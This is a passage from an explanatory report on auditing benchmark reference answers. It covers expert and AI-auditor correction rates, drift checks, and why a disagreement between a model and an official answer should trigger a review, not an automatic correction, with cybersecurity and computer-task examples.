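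In the first round, when an expert was wrong and the model was right, the expert accepted the correction about four times in five. When the expert was right and the model was wrong, the model misled the expert about one time in six. When both were wrong, which happened with 11% of the hidden claims, the audit corrected nothing, so an error that the model shares with the reference answers can easily remain.

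Under this procedure, a human expert or a trusted AI auditor may change an answer based on better evidence from the literature. The researchers keep a written rationale for each answer, numbered versions and a log of changes. They plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the answers have changed, in case the reference set is drifting towards the answers that the models used to challenge it tend to give. They also tested a stricter rule that required a human and an AI auditor to agree on each change. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, so the stricter rule had no clear benefit.

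The three rounds of audits took less of the experts' time than the original labelling, about a third of the total, because each round left fewer disagreements to examine. But the auditors could only compare existing literature. If a published melting point is wrong and nobody has measured it again, reading more papers may not reveal the mistake.

When a model disagrees with an official answer, the disagreement should trigger a review, not an automatic correction. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined 998 questions from cybersecurity tests on which models tended to disagree with the official answer. The official answer was wrong in 23.8% of these cases and right in 65.4%. In the rest, the right answer was uncertain or neither answer was correct. Automatically adopting the models' answers would have corrected at most 238 official answers and replaced 653 correct ones with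 wrong ones.

The reviewer should also be as independent as possible. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the verdict of a program that checks whether AI agents have completed computer tasks differed from the reference answer in 81 of 814 cases. A model from a different family then judged those cases without seeing either answer. This keeps the reference answer from influencing the reviewer, though two models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

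A model that has learned to treat every record in a verified tier as certain won't disagree with any of them, so no audit will begin. Developers would have to check each record with a model that wasn't trained on it. They could split the tier into ten parts, train a smaller model on nine of them and use it to estimate the probability of the records in the tenth, then repeat this for each part. All the readings from one instrument would have to go into the same part, because otherwise a model trained on some of a faulty instrument's readings could rate the others as probable.
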